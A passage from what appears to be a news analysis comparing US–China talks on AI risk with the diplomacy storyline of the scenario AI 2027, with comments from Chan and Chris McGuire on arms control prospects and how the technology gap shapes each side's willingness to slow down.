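Neither government's announcement limits what anyone may build or mentions a pause. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In *AI 2027*, China first proposes arms control in August 2027, and American diplomats ignore it. The real governments were talking 11 months earlier, but about sharing information. Their dialogue shows that rivals can discuss AI risks while they compete, which the scenario doesn't rule out, but it hasn't yet tested whether Washington would accept a slowdown.

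The gap between the two countries may affect how willing each is to bargain. Chan thinks Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In the story, China offers the most when it has fallen furthest behind, and by then the American president sees no reason to stop. If tighter chip rules widen the gap in 2027, Beijing may become more interested in a mutual slowdown just as Washington becomes less interested.
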